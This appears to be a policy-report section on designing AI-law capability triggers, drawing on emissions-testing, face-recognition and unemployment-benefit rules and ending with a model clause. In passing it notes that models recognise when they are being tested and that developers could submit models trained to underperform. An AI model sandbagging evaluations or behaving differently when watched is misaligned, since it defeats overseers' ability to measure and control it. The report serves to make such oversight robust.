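The table compares three pieces of lawmaking with the time agents took to reach a high score on each research suite. The benefits rule comes from the Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), and the emissions test from the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016).

| Process | Start and end | Months |
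|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed June 2025, in force January 2027 | About 18 |
| US rule on extended unemployment benefits | Proposed October 2014, published August 2016 | 22 |
| EU on-road emissions test | Working group January 2011, regulation March 2016 | 62 |
| MLE-bench | Launch to medals in 50% of attempts | 14 |
| RE-Bench | Launch to 90% of runs passing | 15 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Launch to 90% with corrected grading | 15 |
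| PaperBench Code-Dev | Launch to 90% | 16 |

If a legislature had passed a law naming one of these suites on the day the suite came out, and the law had taken as long as New York's to come into force, agents would have reached the listed score two to four months before the duty began. Updating a dated edition through a formal regulation would have been no faster. These are only three examples, and the US rule was not particularly urgent. But it was uncontroversial, and it still took 22 months. The Department of Labor received only one public comment, which raised no substantive issue.

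The same department could act much faster through guidance. In May 2011 it told the states about a new method for rounding unemployment figures and applied the method retroactively from April. The regulation containing that method appeared more than five years later. An agency that wants to replace tests every few months therefore needs a statute that lets it do so without a new regulation each time.

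### Car emissions: a fixed limit and an open route

The European Union's car-emissions rules show how a law can keep a limit while the test changes. A 2007 regulation allowed new diesel cars to emit up to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre under the Euro 6 standard, and let the European Commission set the testing procedures. The cars drove a standard cycle in a laboratory. Manufacturers could design for that cycle, and the Commission found that emissions on real roads were substantially higher. Some cars also had a defeat device, software that reduced emission controls outside the test. AI developers face a related problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

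The European Commission added a road test using portable equipment. A car must stay within its limit on any trip that meets certain conditions. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) sets these conditions partly to stop testers from driving in a way that guarantees a pass or a failure. For example, a trip may climb at most 1,200 metres per 100 kilometres, and evaluators check the speed record afterwards for driving that was too aggressive or too gentle. An AI law could similarly specify how long tasks take an expert, what share involve training a model and how much computing power agents get, and leave the choice of tasks to the tester.

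The rules also changed after adoption. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017) added provisions for cold starts and required some tests with a warm engine, because emissions were still higher than expected in those conditions.

The Commission multiplied the 80-milligram limit by a "conformity factor" to allow for measurement error and give manufacturers time. The first factor was 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams, and a later one allowed 120. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and the General Court of the European Union annulled the higher limits but left the test procedures in place. The court treated the 80-milligram limit as an essential element of the 2007 regulation, which the Commission couldn't change (*The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018).

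That judgment is not settled law, because on appeal the EU's highest court held that the cities' actions were inadmissible, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ville de Paris and Others v. European Commission*. The judgment's reasoning still exposes a risk for AI laws. If a statute sets the pass mark at 73% and the agency switches to harder tasks, correct equating might lower the mark to 57%. A court could conclude that the agency had rewritten the legislature's number, even though the required ability stayed the same. The statute can avoid this by defining the threshold as a level of ability and expressly requiring the agency to recalculate the pass mark for each version of the test.

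The 2016 regulation also offers a way to limit such recalculation. The European Commission could later adjust the limit for demanding or easy trips, but only if the adjustment $TF$ met this condition:

$$\int TF(p)\,Q(p)\,dp = \int Q(p)\,dp$$

Here $p$ describes a trip and $Q$ is how common such trips are in real driving, so the adjustments must average 1. If half of all trips are demanding and get a 20% higher limit, the other half must get a 20% lower one. A similar condition in an AI law would let an agency correct for task difficulty without gradually weakening the threshold.

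The road test began with a monitoring phase in which manufacturers recorded results but faced no binding limit. Such a phase gives officials data before they set a limit. But a year of monitoring would take up most of the 14 to 16 months that the research suites lasted, so an AI agency would have to start collecting scores while the legislature was still debating the bill.

### Face recognition: images that vendors never see

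NIST has long tested face-recognition software on what it calls sequestered data, which are images the developers have not seen. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) lists further safeguards. NIST provides no training images, and the software may not adapt to any data it receives. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. A developer may normally submit software only once every four months, partly to limit how quickly it can tune the software to the test data.

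The last rule would help against repeated testing of AI models. If a model has a 5% chance of missing the threshold in any one test, its chance of missing at least once is about 40% in ten tests, but about 14% in the three that such a rule would allow each year. An agency could reduce the risk further by combining all the results instead of accepting the lowest.

Face-recognition software improved until it made hardly any errors, even on photos that NIST had kept from developers. Machine Design reports that the share of searches that failed fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in a later round. NIST could still measure such small error rates because it has so many images. NIST says its 2019 study of demographic differences used more than 18 million. At a 0.2% failure rate, 100,000 searches produce about 200 failures, which is enough to compare two products. A system with the same failure rate would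 get a perfect score on a 40-task suite 92% of the time. Producing 100,000 research tasks would be far too expensive, so an AI agency needs harder tasks instead.

When NIST obtains a new set of images, it normally tests only each developer's two newest algorithms, so an older product may have no score on the new set. An AI agency that needs to equate two tests should instead keep running older models on both.

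The biggest difference is that a face-recognition company wants a high score to help sell its software, while an AI company may prefer a low one to avoid a costly duty. NIST's custody rules prevent developers from cheating to raise their scores, but not from submitting models they have trained to underperform.

### Unemployment benefits: a baseline that moved

The United States pays extra weeks of unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is unusually high. One of the triggers uses the unemployment rate from a government survey, averaged over three months. It has two conditions, which the Department of Labor describes as a test of whether unemployment is "both high and increasing":

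$$r_t \ge 6.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_t \ge 1.1 \times \min(r_{t-1},\, r_{t-2})$$

Here $r_t$ is the current rate, and the other two are the rates in the same months of the previous two years. The first condition has a fixed baseline, and the second, called the look-back, has a moving one. If unemployment rises from 5% to 10% and stays there, the state meets both conditions for two years, then fails the second because 10% is no longer higher than the earlier rates.

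After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two when testing whether unemployment had risen enough to trigger extra benefits, but not all states did. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011* (2011) shows that Arizona and Washington both had 9.3% unemployment that autumn, no higher than in either of the previous two years. Washington still paid the extra benefits because it looked back three years, to when its unemployment was much lower. Arizona looked back two years and did not pay them, although it would have easily passed a three-year comparison.

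The longer look-back only delayed the problem. In May 2012, eight more states lost the benefits because they failed the comparison, according to the Department of Labor's *Announcement Regarding States Triggering “Off” in the Emergency Unemployment Compensation 2008 Program* (2012). One was California, where unemployment had been above 10% for over three years. The think tank CBPP's *230,000 Long-Term Unemployed Lost Jobless Benefits This Week* reports that more than 90,000 people there lost payments. By August no state qualified. Idaho, the last state to qualify, still had an unemployment rate of 7.7%, according to CBPP's *Extended Benefits Come to an End with Unemployment Still High* (2012).

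A law that compared AI progress with recent years would fail in the same way. Suppose a duty applies when the yearly gain on some capability index is at least twice the average of the previous two years, and the gain rises from 10 points a year to 20 from year one onwards. In year one the ratio is 20/10, or 2, so the duty begins. The ratio falls to 20/15, or about 1.3, in year two and to 1 in year three, so the duty ends after one year even though progress is still twice as fast as it was before year one.

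A gradual acceleration might never trigger the duty. If the pace grows by 30% a year, it more than doubles in three years, but each year's pace is only about 1.5 times the average of the previous two years. A fixed baseline, such as the average pace in 2022 and 2023, would detect both kinds of acceleration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used a fixed historical period in their own thresholds.

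A moving baseline stops a government from paying emergency benefits forever in a state where high unemployment has become normal. But automated AI research doesn't become less risky just because it has continued for two years, so an AI law should use a fixed baseline and state separately when the duty ends.

The benefits programme has a second trigger, which failed for a different reason. It uses the share of covered workers who claim regular unemployment benefits, and since 1980 it has not counted people who have moved on to extended benefits. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) reports that in Minnesota during the pandemic, the official rate fell to 4.80%, below the 5% threshold, and extended benefits stopped. If the rate had included people on extended benefits, it would have been 7.41% and rising. Extended benefits ended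 in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been receiving them.

The programme had lowered the number that its own continuation depended on. An AI trigger that tested only public models could likewise lower the scores it relied on. A company could respond to the duty by restricting its public model's research abilities, as Anthropic restricted Fable 5's, and keep a stronger version for itself.

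Rounding can also affect whether a test is met. Suppose a state's unemployment rate is 7.9%, compared with 7.2% a year earlier. The ratio is 1.097, which fails the look-back if officials drop the third decimal place but passes if they round it. The Department of Labor switched from dropping it to rounding it in 2011. Similarly, METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's acceleration becomes 1.9 if a law drops the second decimal place and 2.0 if it rounds. The Department of Labor also keeps benefits on or off for at least 13 weeks after each change, so that a small error in one survey doesn't stop payments for a few days. An AI law could set a similar minimum period for a score that moves between 35 and 36 passes.

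### Fair notice, capture, false alarms and staff

Companies could object that a secret test doesn't give them fair notice of what the law requires. An AI agency could follow the example of car-emissions rules, under which manufacturers know the limit and the permitted driving conditions but not the exact route. It could publish its procedures, some sample tasks and every task it retires. The duty should begin only after the agency has told the developer its result, so that no developer breaks the law by guessing wrongly about a test it couldn't see. An independent reviewer could handle disputes over individual tasks.

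Capture is harder to prevent. Esposito and Zhang argue that the more depends on a benchmark, the more companies gain from influencing its design. They expect companies to do this mainly through the choice of tasks, including which ones to retire. In their model, companies want tasks that suit their own systems. Under a legal trigger, many would instead want tasks that their systems do poorly on, so a company's proposal for a harder test could be an attempt to delay its duties. Equating removes much of that advantage, but a company might still push for a kind of task at which its models are unusually weak, such as judging philosophical arguments. The agency should therefore publish its reasons whenever it changes the mix of tasks, and the people who write the tasks should have no financial ties to developers.

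How much a false alarm matters depends on the consequence. Let $p$ be the probability that a system really is above the level of concern, $F$ the cost of acting needlessly and $M$ the cost of failing to act. Acting is worthwhile when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which means

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary audit, an audit is justified once the probability passes about 5%. If an unnecessary halt to development does half as much harm as a miss, a halt is justified only when the probability is above 33%. Nobody knows the true ratios, but the formula shows why an audit and a halt should have different thresholds.

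An agency may also lack the staff to run the tests or legal access to the models. The law can provide the access. The European Commission requires manufacturers to make their cars testable by independent parties, for example by supplying exhaust adapters and access to engine data, and sometimes lets manufacturers charge a reasonable fee. After the emissions scandal, EU law also let the Commission itself test vehicles and impose penalties, according to the European Court of Auditors. The agency may need only a fairly small staff. METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half people, although METR had years of experience and the company's cooperation.

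A default rule helps a weak agency because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it also gives the agency an incentive not to produce a valid test, since without one it would have permanent authority over every leading company. The default should therefore lead only to mild duties, such as notices and audits.

### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any law or proposal. It fixes the features of the test that a court or a company might later dispute, and lets the agency choose the tasks.

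1. Capability: A system reaches the threshold if it can complete half of the machine-learning research projects that take a reference expert 40 working hours, with no human help after the initial instructions.
2. Reference experts: A reference expert has at least three years' paid experience in machine-learning research and works with the tools and computing power commonly available on 1 January 2024.
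3. Headroom: The agency may use a test only if a system exactly at the threshold would score between 40% and 60% on it.
4. Custody: A body independent of all developers shall hold the tasks and run the tests. Developers shall submit each system before they use it widely inside the company. The body may test a system up to three times a year and shall count all the results together.
5. Equating: Before replacing a test, the agency shall run the old and new versions on at least five systems, and set a pass mark that requires the same ability. Developers shall keep earlier systems available for this purpose.
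6. Error rates: A system that can complete 40% of the projects shall have at most a 10% chance of setting off the trigger. A system that can complete 60% shall have at most a 10% chance of missing it.
7. Fallback: If no test meets paragraph 3, a system reaches the threshold when it scores 80% or more on the hardest test that meets paragraph 4, unless the developer proves that it is less capable. Until a valid test is ready, the developer shall also report which actions its AI systems may take without human approval.
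8. Consequence: The developer shall notify the agency within 14 days and admit an outside auditor. The duty ends only when a valid test places the system below the threshold.

The headroom rule allows a small test to meet the limits on error. If the tasks are independent, a test with 41 tasks and a pass mark of 21 meets both limits, with just under a 10% chance of error in each direction. In the hypothetical 40-task law, a model with a true success rate of 85% reaches the 90% threshold 26% of the time. The clause is more accurate with almost the same number of tasks because it compares systems in the middle of the scale.

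The 2024 date in paragraph 2 keeps the human baseline from rising as experts get better AI tools. In a few years, however, it will be hard to find experts who can work as people did in 2024. Chan and colleagues point out that human performance is also less reproducible than AI performance. The agency should therefore record the human results once, as early as possible, and use old AI systems to carry the baseline forward to new tests.

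The reporting duty in paragraph 7 follows a suggestion by Chan and colleagues that companies keep lists of what AI systems may do with and without human review. Such a list shows how a company uses its AI rather than how capable the AI is, but it doesn't saturate when models pass a test.

The fallback score of 80% comes from METR's time-horizon curve. If the curve's slope parameter $\beta$ is 1, a system that completes half of 40-hour tasks should complete about 83% of eight-hour ones:

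$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/40} \approx 0.83$$

### The clause from 2024 to 2026

Suppose the clause had been in force from November 2024, and an independent body had held a secret test that gave the same results as RE-Bench. Since RE-Bench's pass mark reflects about eight hours of expert work, the tasks would have been too easy for paragraph 3, and the fallback would have applied.

| Date | Evidence | Result under the clause |
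|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Best agents score half as high as experts when both have 32 hours | No duty |
| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 passes 62% of runs | No duty |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 passes 97%, GPT-5.3-Codex 25% | Duty for Anthropic but not for OpenAI |
| April 2026 | METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours | Duty continues, because the model could be above 40 hours |
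| Nov 2026 | Anthropic declares its own threshold met | Duty has applied for nine months |

The clause would have prevented the false alarm of November 2024, when agents beat experts only under a two-hour limit. In February 2026, it would have replaced Anthropic's survey of 16 staff with an outside audit, because a company's survey of its own employees would be weak evidence that a model was below the threshold.

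That alarm would probably have come before any model reached the clause's 40-hour threshold. METR's central estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, leading models would have reached 40 hours around August, six months after the fallback applied. METR's estimate is too uncertain to rule out that Opus 4.6 had already reached 40 hours. Even if it had not, six months is a reasonable lead time for an audit.

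The clause would not have warned of the speed-up at Anthropic, which METR dated to around October 2025, four months before the duty began. Testing before internal use would have produced an earlier warning, but probably not four months earlier. A lower threshold, such as half of all 20-hour projects, would have had a better chance of giving warning in time.

It would also have left the agency dependent on the fallback for a long time. The best pass rate rose from 62% to 97% in less than three months, so an agency that waited for high scores before ordering harder tasks would have been too late. An agency that began in November 2024 could plausibly have had them ready before February 2026. Two expert attempts at each of 41 tasks, at 40 hours per attempt, take 3,280 hours, or about two months of full-time work for ten experts, though finding the experts and writing the tasks would take longer.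 If the agency had not finished by then, ByteDance's EdgeBench, which appeared in July, would not have solved the problem, because a developer holds its tasks.

The most serious failure is in the wording of paragraph 1, because "machine-learning research projects" could mean two different things. If it means engineering with a measurable goal, as in RE-Bench, the leading models were near the threshold in 2026. If it means open-ended research that experts would accept for publication, they may have been well below it, since the researchers who graded Opus 4.8's two papers rejected both. Anthropic could have offered those rejections as proof that its models were less capable. Two papers would not have been enough, because the 95% interval for the acceptance rate extends to 66%, above the clause's 50% threshold. With ten or twenty papers, the company might have succeeded, and an agency that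 read the clause the other way would have had no clear answer to its argument. The legislature should therefore state what share of the projects must be open-ended, even though it leaves the choice of projects to the agency.
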